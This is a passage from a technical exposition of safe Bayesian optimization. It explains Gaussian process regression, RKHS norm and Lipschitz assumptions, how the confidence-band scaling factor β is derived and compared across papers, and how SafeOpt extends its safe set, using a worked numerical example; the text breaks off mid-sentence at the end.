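# Confidence Sets as Safety Criteria in Bayesian Exploration

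## Learning by trial when some trials do harm

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about a system by experimenting on it when some experiments would damage the system or hurt someone. Engineers face it when they tune a controller on a physical robot, because bad settings can crash the machine. Physicians face it when they search among many possible therapies, some of which cause pain. In both cases, nobody has a formula for predicting which trials will do harm.

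Much of the work on this problem starts from Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that fit a probabilistic model to the trials made so far and use it to choose the next one. The idea goes back at least to 1964. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) dates its first use on robot hardware to 2007, when researchers used it to improve a robot's gait. The methods suit experiments where each trial takes a lot of time or money, because a few tens of trials may be enough. But ordinary Bayesian optimization will choose a bad trial if the result is informative enough, which is unacceptable when a bad trial breaks the robot.

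### The requirement

The form that most later work has kept comes from Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, the paper that introduced the algorithm SafeOpt. There is a set D of possible trials, for instance all settings of a controller. An unknown function f gives each trial x a value f(x). In round t the learning algorithm (the learner, for short) picks a trial xₜ and receives a noisy measurement

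yₜ = f(xₜ) + εₜ.

The goal is to find the trial with the highest value. The constraint is that in every round

f(xₜ) ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. The constraint applies to f and not to the measurement: a lucky reading above h does not make a trial safe.

"Safe" here means "at or above h", and the person who sets h decides how serious a violation is. In their medical example, Sui and colleagues want to rule out painful stimulation of patients with spinal cord injuries. In their film recommendation example, h is the mean of all ratings, so an "unsafe" trial is a film the viewer rates below average. The same function f measures both success and safety in their problem. Other versions use separate functions, as in *PACSBO* (2024), where the reward may be control performance and the constraints may be distances to obstacles. Each function then gets its own model, and the same reasoning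 about safety still applies.

The more important simplification is that trials don't change the system, so f stays the same and the learner can make any trial in any round. Sui and colleagues chose this setting deliberately. When actions can move the system into a new state, there may be no policy that is certain to be safe.

### Why the learner needs a seed set and a smoothness assumption

Without assumptions about f, Sui and colleagues write, this is "clearly a hopeless task". Two separate things are missing.

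One is a first trial known to be safe. Suppose that f varies slowly and the learner has no measurements yet. Since a constant function doesn't vary at all, f could be a constant slightly below h, which would make every trial unsafe. Slow variation alone therefore cannot show that a first trial is safe, and somebody has to supply one. The seed set S₀ contains the trials known to be safe before learning starts, such as a therapy that doctors already use without ill effects.

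The other is a way to get from trials already made to trials not yet made. Take any finite number of measurements, even noise-free ones, and any untried point x. Some function agrees with f at every measured point and drops below h at x. The data fit that function exactly as well as they fit f, so they certify the points where the learner measured and no others. To go further one has to exclude functions that jump about, and the simplest way is to bound how fast f can change. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

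f(x) ≥ f(x′) − L·d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between two trials. A trial that clears the threshold by a margin m then vouches for everything within a distance m/L. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 2, that is a radius of 0.25. The learner can now try points inside that radius, and those with a margin of their own extend the region again.

This stepwise growth cannot reach an excellent setting that lies beyond a wide band of unsafe ones, because no chain of safe steps leads to it. Sui and colleagues therefore judge a safe learner against the best trial it could have reached from the seed set, not the best trial overall.

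### Safe, constrained and in between

A related field, constrained Bayesian optimization, uses much of the same mathematics but requires only the final answer to satisfy the constraint. Stenger and colleagues give the example of a controller that should follow a reference path with as little energy as possible. Without a cap on the tracking error, the best controller would do nothing. Settings that exceed the cap during the search do no harm, and the engineer discards them. A common rule, for which Stenger and colleagues cite *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014) among others, multiplies the expected improvement from a setting by the probability that the setting satisfies the constraint. If the possible gain is large enough, a learner that follows this rule will try a setting that probably violates the constraint.

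A third case, between these two, allows a limited number of failures. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, compare it to a child who falls off a bicycle a few times before learning to ride. In their industrial example, the operators of a drilling machine may break a few drill bits while finding out how to drill faster. Marco and colleagues object that constrained methods may fail any number of times before they find the optimum. They also object that strictly safe methods never leave the region around the seed set, and so miss better regions elsewhere even when a failure would have been acceptable. Their method needs no safe starting point and accounts for how many failures and trials remain.

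The second objection is correct. If a crash means only a lost afternoon, requiring strict safety wastes information. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reserve the strict requirement for cases where even one violation has severe consequences, and they point out that the method then gets no practice phase. In most of machine learning, an engineer can run an algorithm, see it fail, adjust a parameter and run it again. Here, the failure that would reveal a wrong parameter is the one the parameter should have prevented, so the assumptions behind the safety argument have to be right before the first trial. Because measurements are noisy, most methods guarantee safety only with probability at least 1 − δ for all rounds together, where δ is a small failure probability that the user chooses.

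### Gaussian process regression

A model for this purpose has to provide an estimate of f at every untried point and a measure of how far off that estimate might be. Gaussian process regression provides both in closed form, which partly explains its popularity.

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Pick any finite number of points, and the function's values there have a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients fix the process: a mean function, which most users set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. After t trials at x₁, …, xₜ with measurements y = (y₁, …, yₜ), Bayes' rule turns the prior GP into a posterior GP with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

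μ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here kₜ(x) lists the covariances between x and each tried point, Kₜ is the t × t matrix of covariances among the tried points, I is the identity matrix and λ is the model's noise variance. The matrix inverse turns the measurements into weights, allowing for noise and for tried points so close together that their measurements are largely redundant. The mean is then a weighted sum of kernel functions, one centred on each tried point. The variance is its prior value k(x, x) minus the part explained by the trials, which is almost zero far from all data. The measurements y do not appear in the variance formula, so the width of the uncertainty depends on where the learner measured and not on the values it observed.

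The derivation treats f as a random draw from the prior. In the safety problem f is one fixed function, a property of this robot or that patient, and chance enters only through the noise. Fiedler and colleagues insist on the difference, since it means that one cannot simply read a safety guarantee off the posterior variance. The formulas remain useful all the same. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, show that the posterior mean also solves a problem without any prior probabilities. It is the function that minimizes

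Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

that is, the squared misfit to the data plus a penalty on the size and roughness of the function. The symbol ‖f‖ stands for the RKHS norm.

### Kernels, the RKHS norm and Lipschitz constants

A kernel measures similarity. The most common choice is the squared exponential kernel, which with variance 1 and length scale ℓ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

The kernel equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and ℓ sets how fast it falls. Functions drawn from a GP with this kernel are infinitely differentiable. The Matérn kernels, the other common family, allow rougher functions. A smoother kernel can give smaller posterior standard deviations, which make the predictions appear more certain. But Kanagawa and colleagues warn that a smoother kernel also admits fewer functions, so it is more likely to exclude the true one.

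Every kernel comes with its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). It contains all weighted sums f = Σᵢ cᵢ k(·, xᵢ) of kernel functions, together with the limits of such sums. The squared RKHS norm of a finite sum is

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The norm grows when a function gets taller and when it gets more jagged. For ℓ = 1, the smallest norm that lets a function take the value 1 at both x = 0 and x = 0.3 is about 1.01. If the function instead takes the value −1 at x = 0.3, the smallest norm is about 6.7. The heights are the same, so the increase comes entirely from the steep descent. Moving the second point out to x = 3 makes the descent gentle and reduces the smallest norm to about 1.4.

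An assumed bound B on the norm therefore excludes functions that drop sharply between neighbouring trials, as the learner needs. Sui and colleagues note that, for a wide class of kernels, every function on a finite set of trials has a finite norm, so assuming that some bound exists is harmless. The safety argument, however, depends on the value of B. If B is too high, the learner is needlessly cautious, and if it is too low, the learner may make unsafe trials, as *PACSBO* points out. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), there is currently no way to derive such a bound from what engineers typically know.

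Assuming that f is a draw from the GP is different from assuming that f has a bounded RKHS norm. When the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, a draw from the GP falls outside it with probability one. Kanagawa and colleagues add that under suitable conditions the draw lies in a slightly larger RKHS, so the two assumptions agree well for estimating f. For safety, however, the GP assumption supports statements about the probability that a function is safe, while the norm bound supports statements that hold for any fixed function within the bound.

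The Lipschitz constant L is the easier quantity to picture. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′) for all x and x′, so L caps its rate of change. An engineer may know roughly how much a robot's performance can shift when a gain changes by one unit. Estimating L from data is difficult because, as Fiedler and colleagues observe, the trials that supply the data would already have to be safe.

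The two bounds are related. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, sets out the classic result that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·dₖ(x, x′),

where dₖ is a distance computed from the kernel, with dₖ² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). For the squared exponential kernel with variance 1 and length scale 1, dₖ never exceeds the ordinary distance |x − x′|. A norm bound B then also serves as a Lipschitz constant, L = B. The reverse fails. The function |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but its kink at 0 keeps it out of this RKHS altogether, whatever B one allows. Assuming L thus commits the user to less than assuming B.

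### A running example

One small example is enough to compare the rules a learner might use to call a trial safe. Trials are points on a line, and the kernel is the squared exponential with variance 1 and length scale 1. The noise is at most 0.1 in absolute value, and the model uses noise variance λ = 0.01. The safety threshold is h = 0. The seed set is the single point x = 0, where the learner has made one measurement, y = 1, so the true value f(0) lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

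With one data point the matrices shrink to single numbers. At x = 0.3 the covariance with the tried point is exp(−0.045) ≈ 0.956, so

μ(0.3) = 0.956 × 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.95

σ²(0.3) = 1 − 0.956² / 1.01 ≈ 0.095, and σ(0.3) ≈ 0.31.

The same arithmetic at other points gives:

| x | μ(x) | σ(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.99 |

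Repeating the trial at 0, even endlessly, would lower σ(0.3) only from 0.31 to 0.29, because nearly all of the uncertainty at 0.3 comes from its distance to the data, not from noise. To learn much more about 0.3, the learner has to try points closer to it.

The posterior mean is positive everywhere on the line. A learner that used only the mean would therefore judge every trial safe after a single measurement, even at x = 3, where the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is almost its prior value of 1. The weight that the safety criterion gives to σ(x), and the justification for that weight, determine how far from 0 the next trial may be.

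## What makes a set of functions a calibrated confidence set

The scaling factor β multiplies σ(x) to turn the model's output into a band, μ(x) ± βσ(x). If β is too small, the band can lie above the safety threshold at a point where f is below the threshold. If β is too large, no untried point qualifies as safe. Choosing β therefore requires stating exactly what the band has to achieve.

### Coverage

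Write Cₜ for the set of functions that the learner computes from its first t trials. It is a confidence set with failure probability δ if

P( f ∈ Cₜ for all t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a band the requirement reads

P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for all x in D and all t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Statisticians call this property coverage. Since f is fixed, the probability is over the noise alone. Imagine repeating the whole experiment a thousand times on the same robot, from the same seed set, with fresh measurement noise each time. With δ = 0.01, on average at least 990 of these runs produce a band that contains f everywhere and in every round. A run counts as a failure if the band misses f at one point in one round, even a point that the learner never tries. (A Bayesian credible set has a different kind of probability attached to it, one that refers to f given a single data set.)

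A model is calibrated if its sets have at least the coverage that the user asked for. The set of all functions meets this requirement but is useless, because it cannot be used to certify any trial as safe. The goal is therefore the smallest set that provably has the required coverage.

### Why 95% at each point is not enough

A 95% interval extends about two standard deviations to each side and applies to one point at one time. Suppose a clinic's records contain one measurement for each of 100 unrelated treatments, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, and every treatment is in fact just below the safety threshold. The lower end of each interval is the measurement minus 1.96. The chance that this lower end is above the threshold is just under 2.5% for any one treatment, but the chance that this happens for at least one of the 100 is about 92%. If it does, a learner that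 searches for treatments with a lower end above the threshold will find the one with the misleading measurement and try it.

The simplest repair is to give every point and every round its own small share of δ. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, do this for a finite number |D| of possible trials, on the assumption that f is a draw from the GP. They need

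β = √(2 ln(|D|t²π² / 6δ)),

which for 1,000 possible trials, t = 20 and δ = 0.01 comes to 6.0 instead of 1.96. The formula gives infinity when the trials form a continuous range, and it does not apply to a fixed f.

Repeated checking causes a similar problem. Suppose the learner repeats a single trial and computes a new 95% interval from the average after each measurement. The chance that at least one interval has missed the true value is about 19% after 10 measurements and 37% after 100, and it approaches 100% as measurements continue.

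The bound must hold in every round at once, not only in the final one, because the learner uses the data to decide when to stop and where to go next. Suppose that a trial has true value 0 and that the noise is +1 or −1 with equal chance. After a reading of +1 the learner moves on, and after a reading of −1 it measures once more. The average of its readings then has an expected value of 0.25, although each reading is unbiased. The number of readings depends on their values, so a bound for a round fixed in advance no longer applies, but one that covers every round still does, whatever rule the learner followed.

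### An ellipsoid and its shadow

The set behind the band has a simple shape. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, define it directly in the RKHS, as the functions that are close enough to the posterior mean. The set consists of all functions g for which

‖g − μ‖² + (1/λ) Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − μ(xᵢ))² ≤ β².

The norm limits how large and rough the difference between g and μ can be. The sum adds a penalty for each tried point at which g differs from μ. An inequality of this kind describes an ellipse in a plane and an ellipsoid in the RKHS. The ellipsoid is centred on μ and is narrow in the directions that the data constrain and wide in the others.

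At each point x, the band is exactly the range of values g(x) taken by the functions g in the ellipsoid. Srinivas and colleagues use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that |g(x) − μ(x)| is at most σ(x) times the square root of the left-hand side above, and so at most βσ(x). For every x, the ellipsoid contains functions that reach both ends of this range.

The band contains functions that the ellipsoid excludes. In the running example, a function can touch the lower edge of the band at x = 0.3 and the upper edge at x = 0.5 while staying inside the band everywhere. But the posterior correlation between the values at these two points is 0.98, so such a function has a distance from μ of at least 10.5β, over ten times what the ellipsoid allows. A safety rule that checks one point at a time can ignore this difference and use only the band.

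### Where β comes from

It remains to find a β for which f itself lies in the ellipsoid. The proof separates two sources of error. Let **f** be the vector of true values at the tried points and ε the vector of noise, so that y = **f** + ε. Then

μ(x) − f(x) = [ kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹**f** − f(x) ] + kₜ(x)ᵀ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ε.

The term in brackets is the bias, the error that would remain with perfect measurements. It exists because a finite number of values do not determine f, and because the penalty λ‖f‖² pulls the estimate towards zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most ‖f‖σ(x), and hence at most Bσ(x). An assumed norm bound of B = 2 contributes two standard deviations to the band. *Practical Efficient Global Optimization is No-regret* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies optimization without noise, where bias is the only error and the band is |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ Bσ(x). This inequality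 holds even though the paper's algorithm keeps a small positive λ for numerical stability.

The noise term takes more work, since the learner chose later points in the light of earlier noise. Another application of Cauchy–Schwarz shows that the term is at most (σ(x)/√λ)·Nₜ, where

Nₜ² = εᵀKₜ(Kₜ + λI)⁻¹ε.

Nₜ measures the accumulated noise relative to the amount of data in each direction, which is why mathematicians call a bound on it self-normalized. Because Nₜ does not depend on x, a single bound on it covers all points at once, even if there are infinitely many.

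The bound on Nₜ has to hold in all rounds, and here the proof uses an argument about betting. The assumption on the noise is that it is R-sub-Gaussian: given everything that happened before, E[exp(νε)] ≤ exp(ν²R²/2) for every number ν. Roughly, its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation R. Any noise that has mean zero and stays between −R and R qualifies. Now take an arbitrary function g and let a gambler bet on the noise, with a stake of g(xₛ) in round s. Starting from 1, the gambler's fortune after t rounds is

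Wₜ(g) = exp( Σₛ [ g(xₛ)εₛ/R − g(xₛ)²/2 ] ).

Under the noise assumption, the expected fortune after the next round is never higher than the current fortune. This holds however the learner picks xₛ, as long as it picks xₛ before the noise εₛ occurs. A process with this property is called a supermartingale.

No single g is the right bet for every pattern of noise, so the proof averages the fortunes over all g drawn from a GP with kernel k/λ. The average is again a supermartingale, and one can compute it exactly:

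W̄ₜ = exp(Nₜ²/2R²) / √det(I + Kₜ/λ).

The GP serves only to spread the bets here. Nothing in the argument requires f to be a draw from it. Finally, Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. The word "ever" supplies the coverage over all rounds. Taking logarithms gives a bound on Nₜ, and adding the bias gives

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

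Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, said that the standard averaging step fails when the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, and replaced it with a more complicated step that combines two kinds of averaging. Whitehouse and colleagues show that the standard step is enough, by applying it to finitely many directions and then letting their number grow. They also credit Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 doctoral thesis with an equivalent result that later work largely overlooked.

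In the running example, with B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the noise has mean zero and never exceeds 0.1, so R = 0.1. Since λ = 0.01, the factor R/√λ is 1. With one measurement, the determinant is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101, and

β = 2 + √(4.62 + 9.21) ≈ 5.7.

Fiedler and colleagues left out the square root on the determinant in W̄ₜ when they restated the thesis result in 2024. Their printed version would give 6.3. The omission is a slip, because their next lines of algebra hold only with the square root, and the theorem of Whitehouse and colleagues includes it. It does not harm safety, because it makes the band wider.

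### Information gain

The determinant has an interpretation of its own. In the GP model,

½ ln det(I + Kₜ/λ)

is the information gain, the mutual information between the measurements and f. It quantifies how much the measurements reduce the uncertainty about f. Srinivas and colleagues also write it as a sum over the trials, ½ Σₛ ln(1 + σ²(xₛ)/λ), where σ(xₛ) is the standard deviation at xₛ just before trial s. A trial whose outcome the model could already predict adds little to the sum. In the running example the first measurement at x = 0 adds 2.31 and a second one at the same place only 0.34.

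The choice of measurement points therefore affects β. Ten measurements at x = 0 bring β to 6.0, while ten at points so far apart that the kernel between them is almost zero bring it to 9.4. β grows as the learner gathers information, but near the data σ shrinks much faster, so the band narrows there. At x = 0, it extends 0.57 to each side after one measurement at that point and 0.19 after ten.

The maximum information gain γₜ is the largest information gain that any choice of t trials could produce. Sui and colleagues describe it as the effective degrees of freedom of the kernel. It depends on the kernel, the range of possible trials and λ, but not on the measurements, so an engineer can bound β before the experiment starts. Finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable in general. A greedy method, which always picks the point with the largest σ, reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about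 63%, of the maximum, so dividing the greedy result by 0.63 gives an upper bound.

How fast γₜ grows depends on the smoothness of the kernel. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) cites the exact growth rates that Janz and colleagues found the same year. For the squared exponential kernel with d tunable parameters, γₜ grows like (ln t)^(d+1)/(ln ln t)^d. For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν, it grows like t^(d/(2ν+d)). With ν = 2.5, the rate is t^(1/6) for one parameter and √t for five.

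### Four formulas for the scaling factor

The published formulas are hard to compare because their notation differs. The early papers write the band as μ ± √β·σ, so their β is the square of the one used here. Sui and colleagues also use B for a bound on the squared norm. The table puts the formulas into one notation, ignoring one-round differences in how the papers count. Its last column assumes B = 2, R = 1, λ = 1 (or just above 1), γ = 5, t = 20 and δ = 0.01, and m is the larger of 1 and λ.

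| Source | β | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)) | about 810 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))) | 6.6 |
| Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis | B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)) | at most 6.4 |
| Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) | B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(mI + (m/λ)K) + 2 ln(1/δ)) | at most 6.4 |

The first value is 810 because the cube of ln(2000) is about 439, and multiplying it by 300 and by 5 gives roughly 660,000, whose square root is 810. Srinivas and colleagues wanted to know how fast an algorithm's losses grow over time, for which a constant factor is unimportant. Sui and colleagues then reused the formula in the safety theorem of SafeOpt, where the constant determines which trials the learner may make. Suppose that λ = 0.01 and that a tried point clears the threshold by 1. To shrink 810σ below that margin, the learner would have to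 repeat the trial about 6,600 times, even if β stopped growing. The theorem is correct, but a learner that followed it literally would hardly ever leave the seed set.

Chowdhury and Gopalan removed the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm, and they extended the result from bounded to sub-Gaussian noise. According to Fiedler and colleagues, their bound is the one most often used in proofs about SafeOpt and its relatives. For example, *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) builds its safe set on it. The theorem computes μ and σ with λ = 1 + 2/T, where T is the planned number of rounds, rather than with the actual noise variance. In the running example, β would then be only about 2.3. But a model with λ ≈ 1 treats a precise measurement as a very noisy one, so the band at x = 0 would run from −1.2 to 2.2, compared with 0.42 to 1.56 for λ = 0.01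 and β = 5.7. Values of β are therefore comparable only if σ was computed with the same λ.

The determinant forms also remove the need for a bound on γₜ, which may not exist for a custom-made kernel. In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), Fiedler and colleagues observed that a controller needs its uncertainty band only after the data have come in. One can therefore compute β with the matrix Kₜ of the actual trials instead of assuming the most informative trials possible. However, the user cannot tell beforehand how large β will become.

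The 2021 formula is the same as the one in Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis when λ ≤ 1, but has an additional t·ln λ under the square root when λ is larger. In their 2024 comparison, Fiedler and colleagues call the difference negligible in practice, which is right for the usual case where the noise variance is well below the kernel's variance of 1. But with λ = 2 and 100 rounds, the extra term is about 69, and the thesis version is clearly preferable.

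Many implementations use none of these formulas and set β to a small constant such as 2, which gives up the proof of coverage.

### How small β can be

If all trials are fixed in advance, the noise cannot influence where the learner measures, and much narrower bands are possible. For suitable kernels, their width grows only logarithmically with the number of trials. In 2021, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi posed the open problem of whether learners that choose their own trials could also have such bands, which would remove the √γ from β. Lattimore showed in 2023 that they cannot in a continuous-time version of the problem, but left the case of separate trials open.

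Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, settled that case. They prove that for certain kernels the smallest valid β is, up to constant factors,

B + (R/√λ) √(γ + ln(1/δ)).

Their example has two-dimensional trials and a kernel that adds a linear part to a periodic one. The unknown function is simply linear in the first coordinate. The difficulty comes from the rule for choosing trials, which responds to past noise so that errors build up at one point chosen in advance. With probability at least 6/11, the error there, in units of σ, is at least a fixed multiple of the expression above. So a formula that depends only on γ and the number of dimensions, and is valid for all kernels and all learners, can improve on the existing ones by at most a constant factor.

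The result leaves the question open for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels, which engineers use most. Also, a learner looking for good and safe settings does not choose its trials to make errors build up. Smaller values of β may therefore still be possible for particular kernels or learners.

The band can be much wider than a particular case requires. In the running example, with one measurement and noise of at most 0.1, the noise can shift μ(0.3) by no more than 0.095, but the band allows 3.7 × 0.31 ≈ 1.15 for it. This allowance is so large because β multiplies σ(x) everywhere, although σ(0.3) mostly reflects the distance to the data. For trials fixed in advance, Fiedler and colleagues give a bound that keeps Bσ(x) for the bias but computes the noise allowance from the regression weights at x, which gives 0.36 at x = 0.3. Their bound holds for all points but for only one data set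 of fixed size, so a learner could apply it to its seed measurements but would need a further correction to apply it to every later round.

Some algorithms get around the problem by collecting data in batches. They fix all trials of a batch before seeing any of its results, so the narrower bands apply. Their regret, the total shortfall of all trials compared with the best one, grows like √(tγ), up to logarithmic factors. Ma and Scarlett prove that no algorithm can do substantially better for any continuous, non-constant kernel. The standard analysis of GP-UCB, which always tries the point with the highest upper edge of the band, gives a weaker bound of γ√t. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and five parameters, γ√t grows as fast as t itself and guarantees nothing, while √(tγ) grows like t^(3/4). Whitehouse and colleagues recover part of the difference by raising λ with the planned number of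 rounds, which brings GP-UCB to about t^(5/6). These results assume no safety constraint. A safe learner could in principle work in batches, but it would have to wait until the end of each batch before extending its safe set.

More precise assumptions about the noise can also reduce β. The sub-Gaussian condition uses only R, which can be far larger than the actual spread of the noise. This matters for yes-or-no measurements, such as whether a patient felt pain. *Open Problem* (2024), a note on this kind of data, describes the usual bound as likely tight for sub-Gaussian noise but too wide for yes-or-no outcomes. A general bound for outcomes between 0 and 1 has to use R = 0.5. If the patient feels pain in 1% of sessions, the standard deviation is only about 0.1, so the usual formula overstates the noise fivefold when a treatment is nearly safe. *Generalized Kernelized Bandits* (2025) gives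 an inequality that uses the variance of the noise instead of R alone, and the upper bound on that variance may depend on the data collected so far.

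## Acting only where every function in the set is safe

A confidence set narrows f down to a collection of functions without identifying it. The cautious way to use the set is to make a trial only where every function in it is at or above the safety threshold. The safe set is then

S = { x : g(x) ≥ h for every g in C }.

Taken literally, this means checking infinitely many functions, but one comparison is enough. All functions in C are at or above h at x exactly when the lowest value that any of them takes at x is at least h. For the ellipsoid, this lowest value is the lower edge of the band, because the ellipsoid contains functions that reach both ends of the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x). So the condition becomes

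ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h,

where ℓ(x) is the lower bound at x.

In the running example, the lower bound falls quickly with distance from the seed:

| x | ℓ(x) for β = 5.7 | ℓ(x) for β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | −0.82 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | −1.86 | −0.08 |

With β = 5.7, the lower bound reaches the threshold of 0 at about x = 0.14, so the next trial may be at most that far from the origin. The common choice β = 2 would allow a trial up to 0.46 away, but it has no proof of coverage. Suppose the learner tries x = 0.14 and again measures 1. β rises slightly, to 5.9, but σ shrinks by more near the new measurement, so the safe set extends to about 0.28.

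The same reasoning works for any confidence set if ℓ(x) is the lowest value at x of any function in the set. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) uses the set of functions with norm at most B whose values at the tried points lie within a certain total distance of the measurements. This set fits inside an ellipsoid, so its lower bounds are at least as high as the ellipsoid's and it certifies at least as many trials. Computing the bound at each point requires solving a small optimization problem instead of evaluating a formula.

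### Why the risk does not add up

Let E be the event that the confidence set contains f in every round. Coverage means that P(E) ≥ 1 − δ. Suppose that E occurs, and take any round t. The learner picks xₜ from the safe set, so every function in the current confidence set is at or above h at xₜ. Since f is one of these functions, f(xₜ) ≥ h. The argument is the same for every t, and so

P( f(xₜ) ≥ h for all t ≥ 1 ) ≥ P(E) ≥ 1 − δ.

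This bound does not depend on the number of trials. With a confidence set and δ = 0.01, the chance of at least one unsafe trial is at most 1% over the whole run. If each trial instead carried an independent 1% risk, that chance would be 63% over 100 trials. The proof also holds however the learner chooses among the trials in the safe set. Bottero and colleagues state the slightly stronger result that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all points in all safe sets are safe, including those the learner never tries. An engineer could therefore use the final safe set as an operating range.

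E can fail without harm, for example if f rises above the band somewhere or drops below it at a point the learner never visits, so the true chance of an unsafe trial may be far below δ. But the theorem does not limit the damage in runs where E fails. A band that is wrong at one point is often wrong at neighbouring points too, so a run with one unsafe trial may have several.

A guarantee for each round separately is much weaker than one for the whole run. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) draw a large number of functions from a probabilistic model that agrees with the data. They take the lowest sampled value at x as the lower bound, so the safe set contains the trials where every sampled function is above the threshold. The method needs no norm bound and can handle functions with jumps, but it assumes that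 f is a draw from the model, and the theorem covers only one round at a time. In each round, f stays within the range of the samples with probability at least 1 − ν, apart from a small chance that the samples are unrepresentative. The experiments use ν = 0.1. On a real pendulum, the method made 20 trials without a violation, but adding up 20 risks of 0.1 gives 2, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the run as a whole. Guaranteeing 90% for 20 rounds by adding up the risks would require ν to be about 0.005.

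### SafeOpt, one round at a time

SafeOpt, which Tokmak and colleagues call arguably the most popular algorithm in the field, adds a rule for choosing among the trials that the unanimity condition permits. The algorithm works on a finite set D of trials, usually a grid, and takes a kernel, a Lipschitz constant L, a seed set and the threshold h as inputs.

Each round begins with the intervals μ(x) ± βσ(x). SafeOpt intersects the new interval at each point with all earlier ones, and for seed trials it also removes everything below h. If E occurs, every one of these intervals contains f(x), so the intersection does too. The lower bound ℓ(x) can then never fall and the upper bound u(x) can never rise. Without the intersection, they could. Suppose that in the running example f(0) = 0.9, and that the learner repeats the trial at 0 and measures 0.8. The new interval at x = 0.14 has a lower end of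 −0.02, although the first measurement had already certified that point. SafeOpt keeps the earlier, higher bound. (If an intersection is ever empty, at least one interval has missed f, and the engineer knows that E has failed.)

The next step extends the safe set. A trial x′ enters if some trial x that is already in the set vouches for it:

ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Within the safe set, SafeOpt then looks for two kinds of useful trials. A *potential expander* is a trial x for which

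u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

for at least one x′ outside the safe set. If f(x) turned out to be as high as the band allows, then measuring it precisely would certify something new. A *potential maximizer* is a trial whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set. Any other trial is certainly worse than one the learner already knows about, provided that E occurs.

SafeOpt tries whichever potential expander or potential maximizer has the widest interval. It then updates the GP and starts the next round. When no potential expander or potential maximizer has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε, the engineer can stop and use the trial with the highest lower bound.

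Later work, including that of Tokmak and colleagues, often keeps this scheme and replaces only the intervals. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) also does this, deriving intervals for more general kinds of noise.

### How far a safe learner can get

To say what SafeOpt finds, Sui and colleagues first define what any learner could find if it knew f only to within ε and relied on L to move outwards. Starting from a set S, one step adds

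R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x : f(x′) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in S }.

The reachable set R̄_ε(S₀) is the result of applying R_ε repeatedly, starting from the seed set S₀, until the set stops changing. The benchmark is the highest value of f in the reachable set.

The global optimum can lie outside the reachable set because unsafe trials surround it, but also because the grid is too coarse. Suppose h = 0, L = 2, ε = 0.1 and the grid points are 0.05 apart. The learner can classify the next grid point as safe only if the value at the current one is at least 0.1 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.2. If f stays at 0.15 over a long stretch, the learner cannot cross it, even though every trial there is safe. With a grid spacing of 0.02, the required value drops to 0.14, and the learner can cross. An L that is higher than necessary also raises the required value and can block the learner in the same way.

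The theorem of Sui and colleagues assumes that

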